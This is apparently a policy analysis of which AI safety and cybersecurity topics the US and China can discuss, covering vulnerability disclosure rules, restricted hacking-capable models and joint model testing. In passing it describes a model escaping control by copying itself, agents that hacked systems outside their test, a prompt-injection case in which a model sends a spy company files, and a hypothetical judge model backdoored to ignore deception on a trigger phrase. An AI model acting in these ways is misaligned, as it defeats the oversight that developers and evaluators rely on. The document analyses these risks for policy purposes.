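Guest and Williams asked in 2024 what Americans and Chinese could discuss in Track II talks without leaking sensitive information. Their main concerns were proliferation, which means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, and unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a country's systems already are when its government would rather keep that secret.

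An engineer who explains how to train a model to write better exploits contributes to proliferation. If the engineer reveals only that such a model exists, listeners learn nothing about how to build one, but they do learn that the other side has it.

Their cyberdefence example is about how a country can lose by revealing either a strength or a weakness. If rivals know that it is ahead in AI-enabled cyberdefence, they may invest more in sophisticated attacks or look for ways to compete that do not depend on computers. If they learn that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are unreliable, they know what to attack. Uncertainty about what the country can do may also deter rivals, who might act more boldly once they knew.

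Participants in talks can reveal these things without meaning to. Guest and Williams note that it may be hard to discuss which research areas a company is investing in without giving some idea of its abilities. If the American participants talk mostly about AI-enabled cyberattacks, their Chinese counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have become better at them. Some participants may also share secrets on purpose to build trust.

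Openness can also help. Guest and Williams point out that governments have sometimes calmed a rival by deliberately revealing military abilities, for instance by reducing its fear of a surprise attack. It is less clear whether disclosure would speed up an AI race. They cite two mathematical models of such a race. In the earlier model, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, but in the later one it does so only if a small lead in performance greatly improves a developer's chance of finishing first. They therefore argue for caution mainly on national security grounds.

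Some of what they wanted to protect has since become public. AISI publishes figures for how far American models get in a simulated attack, and anyone in Beijing can read them, so participants in talks have less left to disclose about those models. Talks could still reveal what unreleased models, and systems that governments use in secret, can do.

### Where the claim comes from

The argument is that rivals can discuss using AI for safety more easily than they can discuss cyberdefence, because safety work deals with the failures of AI systems, or of software that everyone uses, while cyberdefence protects one country against the other.

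The January 2025 policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, offers some support. Siddiqui and colleagues write in their summary that they set aside topics that were too sensitive or linked to existing tensions between the United States and China. Werner (2025) describes the paper in more detail in *Report Highlights Opportunities for U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Governance*, an article for the auditing company BABL AI. He reports that Track II talks could avoid political obstacles by keeping to non-sensitive subjects, and he lists AI-driven safety evaluations as a possible topic.

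Neither the summary nor Werner's article compares safety uses with cyberdefence. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground and removed the most sensitive topics, so the remaining topics should be easier to discuss than the ones they removed. But they left tests for dangerous capabilities to official talks, as a matter of national security. Werner adds that, according to the paper, sharing evaluation methods could expose sensitive technology. The policy paper is therefore better support for discussing some safety uses than for the general claim that safety uses are easier to discuss than cyberdefence.

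A proposal on China-US Focus similarly separates "technological safety", which includes biased algorithms and flaws in models, from "application security", which includes misuse by criminals and the military use of AI. It aims to move talks away from disagreements and towards shared problems. But one flaw can belong to both categories. A model that follows instructions hidden in a web page has a technical weakness, and a spy who uses those instructions to make it send him a company's files is misusing it.

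The same is true of some safety methods. Guest and Williams consider anomaly detection, which means noticing when an AI system behaves unusually, fairly safe to share because it does little to make the system more capable. But the grid operator in the earlier example also used anomaly detection, and describing its method would have helped an intruder. The methods are similar, but the grid operator used its method to detect people who may work for the other government in the discussions, rather than to monitor an AI model.

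### Testing AI models

Most of the reasons for silence about cyberdefence don't apply to testing whether a model lies to its users. These tests don't require anyone to describe a network's defences. The danger also comes from the model itself, so a Chinese laboratory that learns how an American one catches a lying model does not gain a way into an American computer.

They return when the test is about hacking or weapons. Guest and Williams therefore distinguish two kinds of capability. Offensive capabilities include knowing how to build a biological weapon. Evasive capabilities would help a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server its developers do not run.

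The distinction matters because of elicitation, which means using techniques such as trying many prompts or giving a model extra training to find the most it can do. An evaluator who explains how to test whether a model can write exploits is also partly explaining how to get it to write them. A rival has much less use for instructions on getting a model to escape human control, because the model would escape the rival's control too.

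Guest and Williams add that a government may not want its rival to become better at measuring offensive abilities, since a rival that does not know what its own models can do will find it harder to plan an attack with them. They make one exception for a rival that seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use AI as a weapon, because helping it test for offensive abilities might make everyone safer.

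They recommend discussing two subjects. One is the general rules for safety evaluations, such as how much access auditors need to a model and how to reward them for being thorough and independent. The other is the technical detail of testing for evasive abilities. Evaluators should allow for the possibility that later training, or better software around the model, will make it more capable than it was when tested. They can also simulate actions that would cause harm in the real world, such as sending fraudulent emails.

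Even these subjects carry some risk. A good method for measuring whether an agent can work alone may also help people build better agents. Some advice makes sense only for very capable models, so an evaluator who offers it hints that the laboratory has one.

Evasive abilities have also become harder to separate from offensive ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face reached systems outside their test by hacking. A test of whether a model can escape its developer's control may therefore have to include whether it can break into a computer. Laboratories can probably still discuss tests for lying or flattery in detail, but tests for escape are less clearly safe to discuss than they were in 2024.

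The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a slightly different limit. It suggests that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But it suggests that neither side should explain the prompts it uses to make models reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge it gives models in fields such as biology. A laboratory could then say who should test a model, and at what stage, without revealing a method of attack.

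Cai's main condition is that the United States not have sole control. She supports exchanging evaluation methods and lessons from red teams if the exchange is mutual, but says China would not join an assessment system that the United States had designed alone. Countries can therefore disagree over who designs a test even when the test is safe to discuss.

### Flaws in AI's own software

Many of the programs that train and run AI models are open source, and a flaw in one raises the same questions as a flaw in any other public code. This is not true of software that a company keeps private.

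Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is hardly easier for rival states to discuss than cyberdefence. If an American laboratory found a flaw in the private server that holds its best model and told a Chinese laboratory before repairing it, it would be describing a way to steal the model. Guest and Williams warn against sharing details of how developers protect weights. They also note that the US government is trying to prevent the theft of weights, including by other states. The Chinese laboratory would be among those suspected of planning such a theft.

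The suspicion has grown since they wrote. In June 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create its K3 model, The Jerusalem Post reports. He said Moonshot had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. An American company that believes a competitor has copied its model is unlikely to tell that competitor how its servers work, even though distillation doesn't require a software flaw and patching wouldn't prevent it.

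A laboratory could more easily warn its rival about a flaw in the rival's product. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says the two governments need a channel for notices about AI vulnerabilities, among other things, and suggests that they start by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Such a notice would not describe the sender's own defences, but a warning about a very subtle flaw would show how good the sender's tools were, a small case of the disclosure that worries Guest and Williams.

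A private warning might also cause less offence than a public one, such as the Chinese notice about a "backdoor" in Claude. But a company that hears privately from a foreign government about a security flaw in its product may wonder how long that government has known about it.

### Flaws in code that everyone uses

A description of a flaw in an open-source library does not reveal which ministries use the library or how they protect themselves. The code is already public, and the patch will be too. But until the patch exists, the description is as useful to attackers as a description of any other flaw, and finding the flaw takes the same skill as finding one in a power station. If closeness to hacking made a subject hard to discuss, flaws in open-source software should be hard to discuss.

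In Kimmel's poll of September 2026, seven former American negotiators put only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, closing flaws in open-source software and nuclear risk. Participants rated feasibility from 1 to 5, judging the chance that talks between the governments would make real progress. The six participants from Track II talks or AI safety work were more optimistic than the negotiators about almost every topic.

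In a group of seven, one person's rating can move a topic above or below 50 per cent. Suppose a rating of 3 corresponds to 50 per cent, and the seven ratings for a topic add up to 22. The average is 3.14, just above the line. If one person had given the topic a 2 instead of a 4, it would have been 2.86, just below the line. Kimmel writes that the two topics only "eked out" their place above 50 per cent, so a single changed answer might have altered the result.

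Because Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts, some may have attended the same failed meetings and drawn the same lessons. The poll is therefore weak evidence that repairing software is more feasible than the topic that came third. It is better evidence that people with long experience of difficult talks do not dismiss the idea, though they dismissed most of the others.

The result is evidence that moving away from cybersecurity does not by itself make talks easier. The former officials thought that repairing software was more feasible than discussing biosecurity controls on AI models, even though those controls involve no hacking. They also chose nuclear risk, which is among the most sensitive subjects. Kimmel's discussion of the results does not compare software repair with the defence of state networks, so the poll does not show which is easier. But it suggests that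 sensitivity is only part of what decides whether talks can succeed.

Both topics have other advantages. The two governments had already reached an agreement on nuclear risk. Neither government owns open-source code, and both can work on it without opening their own networks. They could agree fairly easily that maintainers should receive help, but would find it harder to agree on rules for which flaws their own agencies should disclose.

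### Flaws in state networks

A government that uses AI to search its own ministries' networks for flaws is using AI for safety in the broad sense that includes the resilience of society. But such a search is also cyberdefence, and a detailed account of it would show a rival what the government protects and where the weak points are. AI makes such an account more dangerous, because an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview might be able to turn a short description into an intrusion.

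Governments can still discuss cybersecurity without describing their defences. During Xi Jinping's state visit in 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel says the agreement was short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

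Suppose Chinese hackers copied the design of an American jet engine. They would have broken the agreement if they wanted to help a Chinese manufacturer win customers, but arguably not if they wanted to help China's air force prepare for a war. The American company would see the same intrusion in its records either way, and China could always claim the permitted motive.

The 2015 agreement is a poor guide to whether the two countries can discuss cyberdefence, because it restricted spying and did not require either of them to explain its defences. It does show that countries can discuss a subject easily enough and still make a promise that nobody can enforce. Repairs to shared software are easier to check, because a maintainer can test whether a patch works without knowing why a Chinese or American engineer wrote it.

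In 2026 the United States wanted to bring cyberattacks into talks on AI, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. It hoped to discuss cooperation on monitoring attacks directed by AI systems, and had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. The details came from one unnamed source, and a White House official denied that a meeting was planned for mid-September. Even so, the report is a reason to doubt that governments will keep AI safety and cybersecurity separate.

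The proposal could avoid some of the usual difficulty, because a laboratory that catches a customer using its model to attack a hospital can report what the customer did without describing how the hospital protects itself. Both governments would benefit from the report if the attacker was a criminal or an AI agent that had escaped from a test. But if the attacker worked for one of the governments, the laboratory might say nothing, because it would be reporting on a state, possibly its own.

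Xiao, writing from Beijing, also puts cyber risks near the front of the agenda. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The second area is malfunctions of advanced systems, which includes methods of evaluating models. The effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be the least sensitive subjects. Xiao thinks politics is the main obstacle to cooperation on misuse, and that new sanctions just before a meeting could do more damage than any technical difficulty.

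On cybersecurity, Xiao mostly suggests limits on attacks. The two governments could agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. A promise not to attack hospitals would not reveal how any hospital defends itself. But if an AI agent then broke into one, the governments would have to agree on who had sent it, and possibly on whether the break-in was intentional.

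## Who learns of a flaw first, and who may use the tools

A government that promises not to attack hospitals may still know of a software flaw that would let it break into a hospital's systems. If American and Chinese laboratories searched shared code for flaws together, their findings would eventually lead to patches, but spies could use each flaw until it was patched. Who benefits before then depends on who has a tool good enough to find the flaw and who hears about it first.

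### Why governments keep flaws

An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw in a mail server may be able to read the mail of any ministry that uses that server, until the ministry installs a patch. Agencies especially value zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. If the agency tells the maker about the flaw, it helps protect everyone who uses the server but loses its own access.

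The agency's own country often runs the same server. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes how the US National Security Agency (NSA) justified leaving some flaws open anyway. Under its "nobody but us" (NOBUS) reasoning, this was acceptable as long as no other country knew about the flaw and could exploit it.

That reasoning fails if the secret gets out. The NSA had kept a Windows flaw secret, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit for it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used the exploit to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals.

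### How the United States decides

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the product's maker. "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in the flaw. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), even the NSA's hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that the maker should be told.

The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies. Agencies with an interest argue for telling the maker or for keeping the flaw secret, and an Equities Review Board settles disagreements. The board includes the Department of Defense, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also includes Homeland Security, Justice, State,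 Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office, and some of these have more to lose from an insecure internet than they gain from spying.

The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and whether a patch would work. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. It also considers how much American companies and foreign relations would suffer if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

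Some flaws never go through this process. The charter allows agreements with foreign governments or companies to limit what an agency may disclose, and it makes exceptions for some sensitive operations. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid outsiders to open a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI had not bought the technical details of their method, so it said it knew too little about the flaw to submit it to the process.

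If a joint search with China found flaws, a further question would be whether agencies could use them. According to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), the charter requires agencies to safeguard information about flaws that companies, researchers or foreign governments have identified, but that requirement does not by itself bar agencies from using the information.

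Andi Wilson of New America, a think tank, welcomed the charter but objected that it relied entirely on executive action, so a president could change the process without asking Congress. Healey and Daniel argue that the process now has to change because AI will find so many more flaws. If the board spent an hour on each of 1,000 flaws, it would need 25 weeks of full-time meetings.

### China's two-day rule

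In China, the government learns of many software flaws within days. In July 2021, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on such flaws, which took effect that September (Duan and Xie, 2021). The Record reports that the rules give vendors two days to pass vulnerability reports to MIIT. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists a two-day deadline.

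The rules also limit what people can say publicly about flaws. According to the law firm Garrigues, platforms generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they need official approval to publish one during important events. A supplier that fails to fix or report a flaw risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan.

Accounts differ on who has to report a flaw. The Record says vendors, Chambers says network operators, and Che says any company in China that learns of one. In a joint search, only Che's version would clearly oblige a Chinese laboratory to report a flaw in someone else's software.

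One case suggests that MIIT takes the broad view. Late in 2021, an Alibaba researcher found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging library, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure requires. Che writes that MIIT punished Alibaba by suspending a partnership with the company.

The ministry could use its early notice to warn hospitals and power companies, but people abroad worry that it passes the reports to spies. Che cites Atlantic Council researchers who found that the reports reach a national database that China's spy agency can see. According to B2B Cyber Security, a German trade site, the council's experts also assumed that Chinese hackers' steady supply of zero-days came from MIIT's database. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, told Che that the number of zero-day exploits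 from hackers linked to China "exploded" after the rules took effect.

This is stronger evidence that spies can see the reports than that they use them. The increase could have other causes, because more flaws may have been staying in China before the rules existed. Chinese hackers had already disappeared from international contests in 2018, and Chinese researchers' contributions to Microsoft's reward programmes fell sharply in 2020. Outsiders cannot prove that spies use the reports, because they would have to match a database entry with a later intrusion and they cannot read the database. But an American official deciding whether to share a flaw is unlikely to wait for proof.

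A Chinese official could have similar doubts about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI that the White House launched in July 2026. The Treasury, the Department of War and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA run it, and President Trump told the Treasury to consult the NSA's director in setting it up, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Companies take part voluntarily, an important difference from the Chinese rules. The clearinghouse reports flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. But Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* notes that the White House did not say how long participants could keep findings to themselves.

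### Microsoft changes its early warnings

Microsoft had to decide what the two-day rule meant for its own early warnings. It gives security companies around the world advance details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so that an antivirus company, for example, can prepare to block attacks that use a flaw before its customers install the patch.

In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. They compromised dozens of government agencies and corporations, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked details of the flaws. Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025) describes the leak only as something people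 believed had happened.

Microsoft restricted the programme that same month. The new limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, a spokesman said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belong to the programme. They used to receive proof-of-concept code, which shows how to trigger a flaw. They now get a general written description, and only when Microsoft releases the patch, according to Windows Central.

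If a Chinese member received the details of a flaw a week before the patch and reported them within two days, the ministry would know about the flaw for at least five days before anyone could install a fix. Microsoft's new limits remove that gap, but they also leave the Chinese company's customers, who may include the Shanghai offices of American firms, without early protection.

### One flaw, three orders of notification

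Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory search an open-source library together and find a flaw on day 0. The maintainer releases a patch 100 days after hearing about it. That delay is realistic, because Zhang and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

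If the laboratories tell only the maintainer about the flaw, both governments learn of it when the patch comes out on day 100, so neither has had any time to use it in secret.

Now suppose the laboratories tell A's government first, and the government waits 30 days before informing the maintainer. The patch comes out on day 130. Until then, A can protect its own ministries, perhaps by switching off the affected feature, and can break into B's. B is in more danger during this time than if nobody had looked for the flaw, even though it helped find it.

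If the laboratories tell both governments and the maintainer on day 0, neither government has a head start over the other. That may satisfy officials who worry about relative gains. But for 100 days, each government can use the flaw against the other and against everyone else. Two governments would know how to break into a Brazilian bank that runs the library, for example, and each extra person who knows about the flaw could leak it.

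| | Maintainer first | Government A first | Everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer hears | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 0 |
| Government A hears | Day 100 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Government B hears | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 0 |
| Patch comes out | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 100 |
| Days A can use the unpatched flaw | 0 | 130 | 100 |
| Days B can use the unpatched flaw | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Telling the maintainer first is best for everyone who uses the library, but a Chinese laboratory may be unable to promise that. If the two-day rule applies, MIIT will learn of the flaw by day 2, and China will have a 98-day head start. An American laboratory could create the same problem by voluntarily reporting the flaw to GOLD EAGLE.

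Who learns of a flaw first would matter less if repairs were faster. Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Chrome browser team took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws that outsiders reported and credited to an AI system. If a patch took 20 days, MIIT's head start would shrink from 98 days to 18. But most open-source projects have far fewer people than Chrome.

Even when the maintainer learns of a flaw first, the two countries may not benefit equally. In August 2026, researchers using AI models, including one from OpenAI, found severe flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. They told PHP's maintainers privately, and the fix took about two months. A week after the flaws became public, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4 per cent, according to figures Che cites from the tracking firm Censys. China was therefore open to attack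 for longer, though it would have been worse off if a rival had known about the flaws since August.

Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The attacker may have learned of the coming fix or found the flaws independently.

### When two parties find the same flaw

A government that keeps a software flaw secret risks someone else finding it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits, most of which had stayed secret for years. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software. Their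 estimate was higher, with at least two parties independently finding 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws within a year.

An agency with 100 secret flaws would therefore expect to lose about 6 a year by RAND's estimate and 15 to 20 by the other. The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Skilled hackers had chosen to exploit the flaws in RAND's collection, which were probably harder to find than the average flaw reported to Google. RAND's figure also leaves out the cases that should worry a spy agency most, in which a second government found the flaw and kept it secret too.

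AI seems to have made duplicate discoveries much more common, at least among people who use the same tools. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the Linux private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept reporting the same flaws. New Linux documentation says several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds concluded that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", Tom's Hardware reports.

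Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a flaw in an online shop that April and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes his case and a more serious one in Linux. A researcher had agreed with the makers of different Linux versions to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it, before any of the makers had a patch ready.

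People are more likely to report coincidences like these than their absence, and a small test by the software security firm Echo found little overlap between models. Echo had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, search the same three open-source packages. The models reported 121 distinct potential issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. All three models reported only one of these issues, two models reported another 20, and just one model reported each of the remaining 100.

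Echo's figures probably understate how often the models find the same real flaws. Many of the 121 issues may have been false alarms, and different models are less likely to report the same false alarm than the same real flaw. Each model also ran only once, and a second run might have found some of the issues the others found. Still, one possible explanation for the difference is that Torvalds was describing people who run the same tools on the same code, while Echo compared models from different developers. A student using the same model as an American agency may therefore be more likely to find the flaws that agency keeps secret than a Chinese agency using a different model would be.

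If AI does shorten the life of secrets, governments should be more willing to give them up. In the earlier worked example, A was spying through the flaw and would accept a fix only if k, the weight it gave its rival's gain, was below one third. If A expected someone else to expose the flaw soon, it might lose only 2 instead of 4 by giving it up. A would then value the fix at 3 − 3k and accept it at any k below 1.

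Cheaper discovery has a similar effect, because an agency that can easily replace a flaw loses less by disclosing it. But it also makes flaws easier to collect. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* warns that companies that sell surveillance software will be able to find zero-days more cheaply and quickly. An agency that expects a flaw to stay secret for only weeks might also use it immediately, before anyone has time to object.

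### Limits on the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI have limited who can use their best models to search for flaws. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that roughly 50 large companies had access to Mythos Preview, with the aim of fixing flaws before America's adversaries found them (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

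Microsoft was one of them, and it did not expect the advantage to last. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a mid-May meeting where a manager urged engineers to fix as much as they could before 31 May, which Microsoft was treating as the day the rest of the world would catch up. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, which hackers had exploited the year before.

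OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported that the company would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a programme for vetted security teams, through which Echo got access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The US government went further on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order relied on export controls, which limit the goods and technology that foreigners may receive. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the order covered foreigners there, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026).

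Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* stresses that the government had not asked for a complete shutdown and that Anthropic chose one to make sure it complied. American companies that were using the models to repair their software therefore lost access too.

Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government later reversed the suspension, and by November Echo was testing the newer Mythos 5.1.

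### Copying a model through its answers

American officials also want to limit access because a customer can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The White House has accused China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from a company that sells tools for finding flaws. At the June hearing, Ogles listed "adversarial distillation" among the risks to national security. These are accusations, and one model could also resemble another because both learned from similar public data.

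Distillation gives companies another reason to limit hacking abilities in particular. If the public version of a model refuses to write exploits, a competitor cannot collect exploits from it to train on. Distillation also makes joint work with China harder to arrange, because a Chinese engineer who could use Mythos directly could record thousands of examples of how it searches code. An engineer who received only a finished patch would learn how to fix one flaw, but much less about how to build a similar model.

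### Whether restriction protects shared code

An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed. The case for restricting the best tools to defenders depends on giving them a few months to look for flaws before attackers have the same tools. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* collected estimates in May of how far Chinese models were behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average gap at about seven months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought China might be six to twelve months behind Mythos.

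If defenders find a flaw in the first week of a seven-month lead (about 210 days) and the maintainer takes 100 days to fix it, users have more than three months to install the patch before rivals have similar tools. If defenders find it in the fifth month, the patch will probably come too late. Restricting the tools therefore helps most when defenders search quickly, and it does little for maintainers with a long backlog.

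It also works only if other countries do something similar. If the United States restricts access to its strongest models and China does not, criminals can get the same abilities from China, and the reverse is also true, as Geopolitechs points out. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once it has been published. But some Chinese observers see a pattern in which the United States negotiates when its lead is small and restricts others when its lead is large. They may see a request for matching controls as another attempt to hold China back.

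The case against restriction is that the people who maintain shared code live all over the world. Stenberg, who leads curl, is Swedish. Under the June order, Anthropic could not have let him use Mythos 5 to check curl's code, even though many American companies rely on curl and a flaw he missed would have left them exposed too. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues that the White House should get these tools to as many vetted defenders as possible.

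So far, attackers do not seem to have gained much from AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that in the first half of 2026, Garrity's company VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. The US government's list of exploited flaws also showed no increase by late July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Google's own staff had found 401 of the 433 flaws that the company fixed in a recent Chrome update.

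Both sides can use these figures. Supporters of restriction can say that attacks stayed rare because most attackers lacked the best tools. Opponents can say that the tools help defenders more, so more defenders should have them. The figures don't show which side is right, and they predate the October attacks on PHP.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software partly solve this problem, because a Chinese maintainer who receives a report can fix the flaw without using Mythos. But maintainers who depend on these scans get help only with flaws that Anthropic's models can find in the code the company chooses to search.

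Echo's test suggests that this second limit matters. On one of the packages, GLM-5.3 found six issues that passed automated testing and that both American models missed. Its three searches together cost about $22, compared with $303 for Mythos 5.1. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie warned that a defender who relies on one model might miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. American and Chinese maintainers therefore both have a reason to want models from the other country.

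## What joint testing of AI models could give away

A software maintainer who uses a foreign model to look for flaws needs only its answers. American and Chinese researchers who tested a model together would also have to agree on what to ask it, how to get its best performance and how to score the results. A rival could learn something useful from each of these.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of joint research. It could make AI systems more capable worldwide, help the rival more than one's own country, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Saad Siddiqui, one of the paper's two lead authors, also worked on the comparison of American and Chinese documents.

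### The four risks in an automated test

A test measures a model without improving it, so Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on evaluation is unlikely to advance the world's best systems directly. It might do so indirectly, because developers work hard to do well on a difficult test. They add that this could be useful if the test is about safety. Developers may make their models more honest by competing for a low deception score, but competing for a high score on a hacking test makes the models better at hacking.

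The risk of helping a rival more than oneself comes mainly from sharing elicitation techniques, which are ways to get better performance from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction helped evaluators, and some developers now build it into their products. A rival that learns such a technique can use it to improve its own models.

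Suppose an American laboratory has a technique that raises a model's success rate on hacking tasks from 20 to 35 per cent, and explains it to a Chinese laboratory whose model also scores 20 per cent. The Chinese model improves by 15 percentage points, while the American laboratory gains nothing because it already had the technique.

How much sensitive information a test exposes depends on what it tests. Researchers can test whether a model makes false or biased statements without discussing anything secret. But they may need to know how a power grid's control systems work to find out whether a model could shut the grid down.

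The opportunity to do harm depends more on how closely the two sides work together. Writing test questions together gives neither side much opportunity, but running the tests together may require each side to give the other special access to its computers and models, which a dishonest partner could tamper with.

An automated evaluation also needs a judge model, which one country might have to supply. That country could train the judge to ignore deception whenever a transcript contained a certain phrase, and then train its own models to use the phrase. Reviewers can look for a trick like this in ordinary software by reading the code, but they could not find it by reading the judge's weights, which are billions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

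### Why verification and protocols are easier

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research for the four risks. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms, which check claims about AI systems, and on protocols, which are written procedures and good practices. They thought cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations would be harder.

Verification is easier because it can be limited to claims someone has already made. If a laboratory says how much computing power it used to train a model, an inspector might confirm the figure without learning how to train a better model. The researchers compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An evaluation, however, is a search for something new, so nobody can be sure beforehand that its results will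 be safe to share.

Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without explaining how any of their models work. The main danger is political, since countries and companies often use standards to promote their own interests.

An automated evaluation needs a test method and the infrastructure to run it, so it belongs to both of the harder areas. That is a reason not to treat it as an easy subject for the United States and China. Officials in both countries may agree that models should test other models, but a joint test would still reveal just as much.

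However, the ranking is a judgement about broad areas, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of working on each. They say countries need not avoid the harder ones. Some work in those areas looks fairly safe. For example, they think general test frameworks, such as Inspect and Moonshot, probably reveal no sensitive information about national infrastructure. Researchers could also study why tests are unreliable, or test the systems that monitor a model instead of the model itself. Cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in many languages, because no single country has all the necessary knowledge of language and culture.

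Verification is not always safe either. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may also see how the owner protects it. A country that helps design a verification tool could hide a backdoor in the tool and later use the backdoor to fake compliance.

### How safety work can make models more capable

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common example. In a typical version, people choose the better answer in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

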